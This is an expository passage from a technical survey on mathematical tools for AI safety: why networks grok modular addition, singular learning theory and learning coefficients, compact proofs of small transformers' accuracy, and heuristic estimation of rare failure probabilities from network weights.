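Each unit has only one frequency because it contributes more to the margin that way than by dividing its weights between frequencies. Each of a unit's three lists of weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Let $\hat u_k$, $\hat v_k$ and $\hat w_k$ be the strengths of frequency $k$ in the three lists. With suitable phases, the unit's average contribution to the margin is proportional to $\sum_k \hat u_k \hat v_k \hat w_k$, and the limit on its size is $\sum_k (\hat u_k^2 + \hat v_k^2 + \hat w_k^2) \le 1$. If the unit uses one frequency, each squared strength can be $1/3$, and the sum of products is $(1/3)^{3/2} \approx 0.19$. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each squared strength is $1/6$, and the sum is only $2 \times (1/6)^{3/2} \approx 0.14$.

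The network as a whole benefits from having every frequency. For $p = 113$, the 56 cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and to $-\tfrac12$ for every wrong one, so the right answer scores far above all the others.

Morwani and colleagues proved their theorem to explain results that others had already observed, so it was not a prediction made in advance. But it gives an exact margin and an exact form for the weights, which experiments could have contradicted. Networks that they trained under conditions similar to the theorem's approached that margin, and almost every unit had a single frequency. In a more ordinary network, with ReLUs and standard weight decay, units typically had about 90% of their strength in one frequency.

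Nanda and colleagues' transformer lies outside the theorem's conditions. Someone who applied the theorem anyway would have correctly predicted that the transformer uses trigonometric functions, but would have expected 56 frequencies when it used only five. A bigger limitation for safety arguments is that the theorem requires the training set to contain every pair, which leaves no new inputs to generalise to. The theorem therefore explains why a network adds using trigonometric functions, but not why the network gets unseen sums right.

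### How many examples a network needs

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, directly address performance on unseen sums. They argue that generalisation is delayed because the network first learns in a way that cannot generalise on this task, and only later switches to one that can.

A network is in the *kernel regime* while its weights stay so close to their starting values that its output is nearly linear in the changes. This is the approximation that control engineers use for deep networks, with the derivative $J$ now taken at the starting weights. Training can then combine the features that the random starting weights happen to provide, but cannot create new ones. The prediction for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum over the training inputs $x_i$ of

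$$K(x, x_i) = J(x)\cdot J(x_i),$$

the *kernel*, which measures how similar the network's features make two inputs. In the *feature-learning* or *rich* regime, the weights move far enough to change the kernel itself.

Fixed features are poorly suited to learning modular addition. In an idealised, very wide network, the similarity between two pairs of numbers depends only on whether they share their first number or their second. To predict 5 + 7, the network can use other sums that start with 5 or end with 7. None of those equals 12, because each answer occurs once in every row and column of the addition table. The only clue is which answers are missing from the row and the column, and this helps little until the network has seen a large part of the table.

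Mohamadi and colleagues prove a more general version for any kernel method where relabelling the numbers does not change the task's difficulty. For some constant $C$, if such a method is trained on fewer than $Cp^2$ pairs, its expected squared error on the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. They also prove that such methods can fit the training examples perfectly if the network is wide enough, which matches the first phase of grokking.

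For the rich regime, they prove that a network generalises if it fits the training data with a nearly maximal margin relative to the size of its largest weight. The number of training pairs it needs grows like $p^{5/3}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a technique that gave loose numbers for image classifiers but gives an informative growth rate here.

The two rates are far apart only for large primes. For $p = 113$, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,640, or 21% of all pairs, and for $p = 10{,}007$ it is under 5%. Neither theorem gives usable constants, so nobody could have used them to calculate whether 30% of the pairs would be enough for a network to learn addition modulo 113.

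The lower bound also concerns squared error, which can be high even when every answer is right. If a network gives the right answer a score of 0.01 and every other answer a score of 0, it always picks correctly, but its squared error is almost as large as if it had output only zeros. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that a similar limit holds for accuracy but have not proved it.

Their experiments provide better evidence. In both a two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. They also reduced the starting weights. A network with tiny weights has to change them a lot to fit anything, so it should leave the kernel regime before it can memorise. As expected, smaller starting weights shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and small enough ones removed it, although training took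 longer. This is a stronger test of the theory than matching known results, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it.

An engineer could use this finding to choose starting weights that make a long period of memorising less likely. However, the proof depends on a symmetry of the addition table, and few practical tasks have a similar symmetry.

### The simplest solution that fits

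Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is much more general. It estimates how strongly a Bayesian learner prefers one solution to another, using each solution's loss and the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is not much higher.

Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $u^2 + v^2$. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc, whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, the weights can change by equal and opposite amounts without affecting it, so the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip, whose area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. In general, the volume of such settings shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^c$, where $c$ is the *learning coefficient*, which is 1 for the disc and $\tfrac12$ for the strip.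 If the data determine all $d$ weights independently, $c = d/2$. Neural networks usually have a smaller coefficient, because many changes to their weights cancel out.

A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. Around a solution, most of the probability lies where the loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, a region with volume of roughly $n^{-c}$. The total probability is therefore proportional to about $e^{-nL}n^{-c}$. Its negative logarithm is the solution's *free energy*:

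$$F \approx nL + c\ln n.$$

The solution with the lowest free energy gets the most probability.

Suppose that a simple solution has $L = 0.01$ and $c = 5$, and a complex one has $L = 0$ and $c = 50$. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 146 and 461, so the simple one is overwhelmingly favoured. With 100,000, they are about 1,058 and 576, and the preference is reversed. The two are equal when

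$$0.01\,n = 45 \ln n,$$

which happens near $n = 48{,}600$. The change is abrupt. A thousand examples beyond that point, the complex solution is already about 9,000 times as probable as the simple one.

If all of the simple solution's extra loss came from night landings, a Bayesian learner would keep neglecting them until it had nearly 50,000 examples. The preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong rule when two rules have equal loss. The skin-lesion classifier that D'Amour and colleagues describe relied on doctors' ink marks, and spotting ink is probably simpler than recognising cancer.

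The coefficient plays a role like description length in a compression bound. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the leading terms for a model's complexity and its generalisation error in Bayesian learning as $c \ln n$ and $c/n$ respectively. With $c = 50$ and 48,600 examples, the error is about 0.001 nats per example. This is an approximation for large $n$, averaged over a Bayesian learner's possible networks, so it does not provide the confidence level a safety case would need. The free-energy formula also omits smaller terms, which can move the switching point in the example by thousands of examples.

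### Measuring the coefficient during training

Exact coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network. For the rest, researchers use a method that Lau and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, a program takes many small steps, each combining a move that lowers the loss with a random disturbance. A pull towards $w^*$ keeps it nearby. The estimate is

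$$\hat c = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss during the walk} - L(w^*)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the walk keep closer to the minimum. A direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss, however steep it is, and a flat direction adds nothing. Multiplying by $n\beta$ thus counts one half for each direction that the data pin down.

Lau and colleagues compared the estimates with known coefficients in networks of up to about 100 million weights that had no non-linear functions. The walk's settings need tuning because a step size that suits one network can be too large for another. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a grid search over 25 combinations of settings for a small network that learned addition modulo 53.

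In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the coefficient through grokking. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations and 1,024 hidden units to add modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After the networks had fitted the training data, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell. The peak came before a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen pairs. Because the estimate uses only training data, developers could in principle use it to detect a change that no held-out example has revealed. A simpler measure, the average curvature of the loss, peaked at about the same time, so most of the early signal may come from curvature. The two measures diverged only after the networks had generalised, when the coefficient kept falling and the curvature rose.

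Their theory is less conclusive than these measurements. They derive a coefficient of $K(3p-1)/2$ for the solution that generalises, where $K$ is the number of hidden units, and at most $pK/2$ for the solution that memorises. For the networks in the experiment, these come to 80,896 and at most 27,136, so by these formulas the generalising solution is more complex. The comparison may be unfair, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, while the generalising one counts both layers and assumes that every unit does something different. If the trained network had only 343 distinct units, its coefficient would drop just below 27,136. Even so, nobody could have used the formulas to predict which solution the network would end up with. The claim that memorising has the higher coefficient rests on the estimates made during training. The generalising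 formula did correctly predict that the final coefficient would grow in proportion to both $p$ and $K$.

Researchers have also applied the coefficient to language models. Cullen and colleagues cite work by Hoogland and colleagues (2025), who found that changes in the coefficient during the training of small models coincided with new linguistic abilities. Others have estimated it separately for parts of a model. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), these refined coefficients have shown how attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, come to specialise. In such studies, researchers match the coefficient's curve to abilities they have identified by other means.

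Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, list applications to models with up to 9 billion weights but doubt that the usual estimates are reliable at that scale. In the billion-weight model Pythia-1B, the random walk with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the result depended on the pull and hardly at all on the data.

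Ji and colleagues therefore measured the curvature of the loss within a region where predictions stay the same, for all 144 attention heads and other components at 154 points in training. They compared the results with how much each component contributed to matching brackets. Changes in curvature and changes in contribution had a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the measure is only a weak guide to which component is learning the skill. The correlation is also for curvature, not the learning coefficient itself.

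*Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure by using the theory to choose how much weight to give each part of the training text, in order to change how a particular circuit forms. The researchers must choose the weights before they see the result, which is closer to prediction than matching a curve to abilities afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants forecasts of this kind for alignment. In *Learning Theory*, it asks whether learning coefficients could predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

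### Does gradient descent share the Bayesian preference?

A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether the Bayesian account predicts which solution gradient descent finds.

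Grokking shows how much gradient descent can differ from a Bayesian learner. Suppose that the memorising and generalising solutions both have zero training loss, with coefficients of 50 and 5 respectively, as in the earlier example. With 3,830 training pairs, their free energies differ by $45 \ln 3{,}830 \approx 371$, so a Bayesian learner would consider the memorising solution $e^{371}$ times less probable. Gradient descent can nevertheless stay at that solution for thousands of epochs. The number of examples stays fixed during that time, so the free energy does not determine when the network switches. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and use the theory only to predict which solution is preferred, treating the timing as a separate question about optimisation.

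One reply is that training usually computes each update from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Cullen and colleagues point out that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like a random walk that samples from a Bayesian distribution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also treats the correspondence as approximate, and describes the path of gradient descent as fractal. But batch noise cannot have made Nanda and colleagues' transformer grok, because they computed every update from the whole training set. Weight decay caused the grokking in that case. A defender could reply that weight decay acts like a prior that favours small weights, but that would not explain a preference for solutions with a lot of room around them.

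The theory can also be defended without the claim about Bayesian learning, by treating the coefficient as a measurement of the loss surface and judging it by whether it tracks what networks learn. It did so in the experiments on addition modulo 53, and this seems the most defensible use of the theory at present. Developers could use the coefficient to monitor training for unexpected changes, but they would still need other evidence of what the network had become. A proof about the finished network does not depend on how training produced it.

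## Short proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Researchers can then try to use that algorithm in a proof about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. General-purpose verifiers, like those applied to ACAS Xu, don't use such an algorithm. Gross and colleagues wanted to find out whether using one makes a proof shorter.

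### The brute-force proof

Each network receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible lists. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds, each with about 8,300 weights, on 384,000 random lists, or less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. Gross said in an interview with Filan (2025), *40 – Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this takes about a minute. The proof is valid, but it doesn't explain why the answers are right, and its length grows exponentially with the length of the lists. For lists of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. At the other extreme,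 proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation.

Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a theorem that, for any network with this architecture, the number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic needed to run the program, which leaves out the work of finding the proof. They measured its tightness by the ratio of proved to true accuracy.

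### How the networks find the maximum

Transformers combine information from different positions with a mechanism called attention. In these networks, every number $t$ in the list gets an attention score $s(q,t)$, which also depends on the last number in the list, $q$. The network turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(q,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,t_j)}}.$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

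$$\ell_c = D(q,c) + \sum_i \alpha_i V(t_i,c)$$

and returns the answer with the highest score. $V(t,c)$ is how strongly attention to $t$ favours the answer $c$, and $D(q,c)$ is a direct contribution from the last number. These formulas leave out some small terms that depend on the order of the list.

Gross and colleagues found the same algorithm in all 151 networks. The attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever $t$ rises by 1, almost regardless of $q$, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. $V(t,c)$ is largest when $c = t$, so the network copies whichever number gets the most attention. The copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

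Suppose a network followed this algorithm exactly, with $V(t,t) = 22$ and every other value of $V$ and $D$ equal to zero. Let $m$ be the largest number in the list. If the other three positions all hold $m-1$, together they get about 87% as much attention as $m$ does. Smaller numbers get even less, and extra copies of $m$ increase its share. So in all 16,777,216 lists, $m$ gets more than half of the attention and scores more than 11, while every other answer scores less than 11.

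The real networks have small extra terms that the argument ignores. With three copies of $m-1$, the right answer leads by only about 1.5, while typical values of $D$ have a magnitude of about 2.5. A proof about a real network must show that such terms do not change the answer, or exclude the lists where they might from its count.

### Treating lists together

Take the list (50, 12, 30, 7), whose maximum is $m = 50$ and whose last number is $q = 7$. The network prefers 50 to a wrong answer $c$ when $\ell_c - \ell_m$ is negative. Multiplying this difference by the positive number $\sum_j e^{s(q,t_j)}$ does not change its sign, and turns it into a sum with one term for each position:

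$$\sum_i h(t_i), \qquad h(t) = e^{s(q,t)}\big[D(q,c) - D(q,m) + V(t,c) - V(t,m)\big].$$

Since $h(12) + h(30)$ is at most twice the larger of the two terms, the sum for (50, 12, 30, 7) is no greater than the larger of the sums for (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 30, 30, 7). If the network gets these two lists right, it must also get the original list right.

The proof therefore only needs to check lists in which every position holds the same number, apart from the last position and one copy of the maximum. Ignoring order, there are 89,440 combinations of maximum, last number and repeated number. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (64 here), and no longer exponentially with the length of the list.

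The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, using about four million times less computation than brute force. This is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, partly because the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. When a check fails, the proof also excludes some lists that the network gets right. For instance, if the network fails on (50, 49, 49, 7), the proof cannot count (50, 49, 12, 7) as correct, although replacing a 49 with a 12 usually makes the task easier.

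Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on longer lists, some with 128 possible numbers. For lists of 20 numbers up to 63, the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% on average. This is their most impressive result, because there are too many such lists to check one by one.

### What shorter proofs give up

To go below cubic length, a proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do this by using the fact that the network gives very little attention to numbers far below the maximum, which lets the proof replace them all with one worst case. This works only if every number in the list is either equal to the maximum or at least some gap below it. The proof counts the network as wrong on all other lists. If the gap were always 4, only about $(61/64)^4 \approx 83\%$ of lists would qualify, so the proof could not establish a higher accuracy even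 for a perfect network. Gross and colleagues let the gap vary from case to case.

The proof also loses accuracy by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes $+10$ for some last numbers and $-10$ for the rest, and another part always contributes the opposite. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives $-20$. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. This raised the sub-cubic proof's average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

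A further step simplifies the attention scores. The table of scores for all $64 \times 64$ pairs of numbers is a product of four weight matrices. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 600 times as strong as the next. The proof can compute this pattern exactly and put an upper limit on the rest.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
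| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the rest | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last two proofs are no shorter than the plain sub-cubic one for a network of this size. Simplifying the attention scores would reduce the computation in a larger network, but Gross and colleagues could not find a similar shortcut for the copying table $V$, which still accounts for much of the computation.

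Across all 102 strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Tightness also depended on the quality of the simplification. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

### Small errors that might add up

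Suppose a network adds up 100 independent terms, each either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Their sum can be as large as 1, but its size is typically about 0.1, because most of the terms cancel. A proof that saves time by using only the sizes of the terms, instead of adding them up, has to allow for a sum of 1. If the proof treats later steps the same way, the overestimate can grow at each one.

This happened with the attention scores. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, they removed the strongest patterns, and what was left looked like random noise. This noise changed the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is nearly harmless. But to find the 1.85, they had to multiply out the four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid.

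They tried several limits that took less computation. Multiplying the greatest factors by which each of the four matrices can stretch a vector gave a limit of 43. A cruder measure of each matrix's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gave 2,732, which is too loose for the proof to rule out even that 0 gets more attention than 63. A more careful method that still avoided multiplying the matrices gave 97. With that limit, the proof can guarantee that the larger of two numbers gets more attention only if they are at least 14 apart, and only about 40% of lists have a gap that large below the maximum. The proved accuracy for this network was 29%.

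Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. One possible remedy is to change the network. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects to fine-tune networks so that the noise shrinks enough for a proof. This is harder when the terms that act as noise in one calculation are useful in another. The alternative is to drop the worst-case assumption. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, is trying to do this with the mathematical explanations it describes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

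### Modular addition and groups

The networks that find the maximum have no ReLUs or similar units, which most networks rely on. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, extends the method to networks that have them. The main idea, as Gross explained it to Filan, is that the ReLU layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one of the thin boxes that make up the area under a curve.

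A simplified version shows why this produces addition. Let $A$ and $B$ be the angles that represent the two inputs, and $C$ the angle for a possible answer. A unit with phase $\varphi$ computes $\text{ReLU}(\cos(A-\varphi) + \cos(B-\varphi))$ and adds this, multiplied by $\cos(C - 2\varphi)$, to the answer's score. If there were infinitely many units, with phases spread evenly around the circle, the total would be

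$$\int_0^{2\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(A-\varphi)+\cos(B-\varphi)\big)\cos(C-2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \frac{4}{3}\left|\cos\frac{A-B}{2}\right|\cos(A+B-C).$$

This is largest when $C = A + B$, except when the middle factor is zero. A proof then has to show that the sum over the real network's units is close enough to the integral. For this part of the network, the work is roughly proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas the work for brute force is roughly proportional to their product.

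The resulting bounds were still loose. Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and in the trained networks these errors largely cancel. Gross said the researchers did not understand why, so they could not use the cancellation in the proof.

Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied networks that combine elements of a group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. They wrote down an idealised network, calculated how far a real one could differ from it and still give the right answer, and bounded the actual difference. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of the algorithm gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. The methods for bounding errors carried over from the maximum-finding networks, and according to Gross, bounding those errors took up essentially all of the proof.

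### An attempt on language models

People found the algorithms in these small networks by hand, which is impractical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate the process with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the model's internal activity. For each token, the crosscoder describes the activity in every layer as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. If features did not affect one another, a proof could follow each feature through the model once, instead of following every text.

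Features do affect one another, and the crosscoder's description is only approximate. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the limit on the error at layer $l$, $K_l$ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_l$ the new error introduced there. Then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the upper bound on the total error after eight layers is 2.55. The layers add only 0.08 of this themselves, and the other 2.47 accounts for how much later layers could magnify earlier errors.

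The experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. At a typical unit, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80% but also increased its reconstruction error by about 20%. The higher share makes a proof that follows one feature at a time more realistic. The method gave informative bounds for individual layers, but its bound for the whole model was vacuous.

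Gross told Filan in 2025 that he did not expect compact proofs about the large models companies deploy, except proofs that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few that are almost identical, such as two capitalisations of a word. He saw more hope for high-stakes uses where developers would be willing to change a model to make such proofs possible. The York researchers similarly restricted their network so that engineers could analyse it.

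### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues see their proofs less as safety guarantees than as a way to grade explanations. Many tests of an explanation remove the parts of the network that it treats as unimportant and check that the network still behaves the same way. An explanation that treats the whole network as important always passes, because nothing is removed. But a proof based on that explanation would be as long as a brute-force proof, and its length would show that nothing has been explained. A simple but wrong explanation would give a loose bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

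Gross and colleagues support this by measuring how much each proof leaves unexplained, and find that shorter proofs leave less. However, the measure roughly counts what a proof has to check by enumeration, which also accounts for much of a proof's length, so some of the correlation follows from how the measure is defined.

A harder problem is that people can understand a network well and still have no short proof. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. By that test, they were right to leave it out of their explanation, but a proof must still bound its effect. They respond that a short proof requires explaining both how a network could do the task and why this particular set of weights does it that way. That is a reasonable standard for a safety case, but an explanation held to it may get a low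 grade more because of unexplained noise than because of any mistake about the algorithm.

People can also find a short proof without learning much about the network. Gross and colleagues noticed that attention scores rise almost linearly with the size of the number, but none of their proofs needed this fact, so nothing would have led an automated search for short proofs to find it. They acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

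### Which inputs the proofs cover

The proofs cover every possible list, including the 97.5% or more that a network was not trained on. They therefore bound how well it generalises within this set, without the confidence level or independent samples that a statistical bound needs. A random test would be better if only average accuracy mattered. As with the runway detector, 26,500 random samples would give the accuracy to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, while the cubic proof guarantees a figure 4.6 points below the actual accuracy.

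The proof also identifies groups of lists on which the network is certainly right. An engineer could trust the network on those groups and use conventional software for the rest. Reweighting the groups can give a bound for any other distribution of lists, although the bound could be zero if most of the new inputs fall in groups that failed. All this assumes exact arithmetic, since Gross and colleagues left rounding errors to future work.

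The set of inputs is finite, and a simple formula gives the right answer for each. The guarantee does not cover a list of five numbers or a number above 63. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be a bound on its loss over a fixed collection of text. Filan pointed out that such a bound would not address a rare catastrophic answer to a future question. Gross suggested instead proving a claim about all sequences up to a certain length, with a second model classifying each output as harmful or not. He accepted that this classifier would be a weak stand-in for safety, but hoped that a short enough proof would let people see why the outputs passed. Almost all token sequences are gibberish, so an average over all of them would hardly reflect failures on meaningful questions.

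## Estimating the probability of rare failures from the weights

A proof has to allow for many small errors all adding up in the same direction, which is why Gross and colleagues' short proofs gave loose bounds. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to replace the proof with a *heuristic estimate*, which treats the errors as unrelated unless somebody has found a connection between them, so most of them cancel. But the estimate can be wrong, and it may need revising if somebody finds a new connection. The Center wants such estimates for failures too rare to find by testing.

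### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains the idea with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If we know of no connection between whether $x$ is prime and whether $x+2$ is prime, we multiply the two probabilities by default, which gives about $1/(\ln x)^2$. Adding this up for every $x$ below one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

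The chance that $x+2$ is prime does depend on whether $x$ is prime. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles that chance. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers it by less. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

The same method fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts about 6,250 pairs below one million, but one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimate can be wrong. The number of pairs can be unusually high or low by chance, or the estimate can miss a connection that would change the calculation. A heuristic probability accounts only for errors due to chance. Until someone notices that one number in each pair must be even, the method assigns a probability of 1 to the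 false claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1.

### Passing means and covariances through a network

To apply this to a network, an analyst starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and works out how each layer changes it. Suppose that the inputs $x$ are independent standard Gaussians, meaning that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A single unit with weights $w$ computes $z = w \cdot x$. Its mean is 0 and its variance is the squared length of $w$. If $w$ has length 1, $z$ is itself a standard Gaussian, and

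$$\Pr[z > 6] \approx 9.9 \times 10^{-10}.$$

The analyst found a probability of one in a billion from the length of the unit's weight vector, without running the unit. By the rule of three, sampling would need about 3 billion draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

If the inputs to a full layer with weight matrix $M$ have means $m$ and covariances $S$, its weighted sums have means $Mm$ and covariances $MSM^{\mathsf T}$, and both formulas are exact. The ReLU is harder to handle because its output is not Gaussian even when its input is. For example, if $z$ is a standard Gaussian, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. *Covariance propagation* calculates the new means and covariances, treats the outputs as Gaussian anyway, and repeats this at the next layer.

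If $z$ is a standard Gaussian, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as $\text{ReLU}(z)$ approximates the probabilities of its typical values well. The probability that $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is more than one standard deviation above its mean is 16.3%, and the approximation gives 15.9%. At six standard deviations, the true probability is one in 21,000, because $z$ only has to exceed 3.9, but the approximation gives one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of almost 50,000.

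Adding up many independent units makes the total nearly Gaussian again, which is why wide networks are easier to analyse. But units that share inputs are rarely independent. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 standard Gaussians divided by 10. If they are independent, the output has variance 1 and exceeds 6 with a probability of about one in a billion. If they are jointly Gaussian and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the variance rises to 1.99 and the probability to about one in 100,000.

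Covariance propagation would catch this because it tracks pairs, but it can miss dependence that leaves the covariance at zero. Let $a$ be a standard Gaussian, and let a coin flip decide whether $b$ equals $a$ or $-a$. The two are uncorrelated, so $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ has variance 1, and covariance propagation would again estimate the chance of exceeding 6 at one in a billion. But half the time $b$ equals $a$ and the output is $\sqrt2\,a$, so the true probability is about 5.5 in a million, or 5,600 times the estimate.

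A better approximation also tracks higher-order *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means and second-order ones are covariances. Those of third and higher order describe how three or more quantities vary together, and are zero for a Gaussian. In the coin-flip example, the fourth-order cumulant of $a, a, b, b$ is 2, which shows that $a$ and $b$ tend to be large at the same time. Tracking every cumulant is impractical because a layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and over 4 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering separately.

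### Rare outputs of small transformers

The Center's first attempt at this problem was *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used trained transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The rare event was that a particular token got the highest score as the next token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, in which each token was drawn independently.

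To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually miss the event.

Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change of distribution. In the earlier example, one could draw $z$ from a Gaussian with mean 6, so that half the draws exceed 6. Each draw above 6 is then weighted by the ratio of its original probability density to its new one, $e^{18-6z}$. A thousand draws estimate the one-in-a-billion probability with a standard error of about 8% of its value. For a language model, the new distribution has to favour inputs that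 raise the target token's score. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods try to estimate the probability without finding an input that causes the event. The simpler one fits a Gaussian-like curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second records the model's final internal activity on each input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, so it can combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

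If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the loss is $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
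| Curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, and the random walk did best on the two larger models. However, even its loss of 1.48 is slightly worse than the loss from overestimating every probability tenfold. Wu and Hilton also improved each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. This adjustment would not be possible for a failure whose true probability can't be measured.

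The recombination method improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling. More samples would have removed any other error, so the remaining error must come from the assumption that the two parts are independent. They were uncorrelated but not independent, like $a$ and $b$ above.

Wu and Hilton still prefer to work on methods that do not search for failures. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, so it can fail when testers could not deliberately cause the event either. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input whose hash is all zeros, but treating the output bits as independent coin flips gives a probability of $2^{-256}$.

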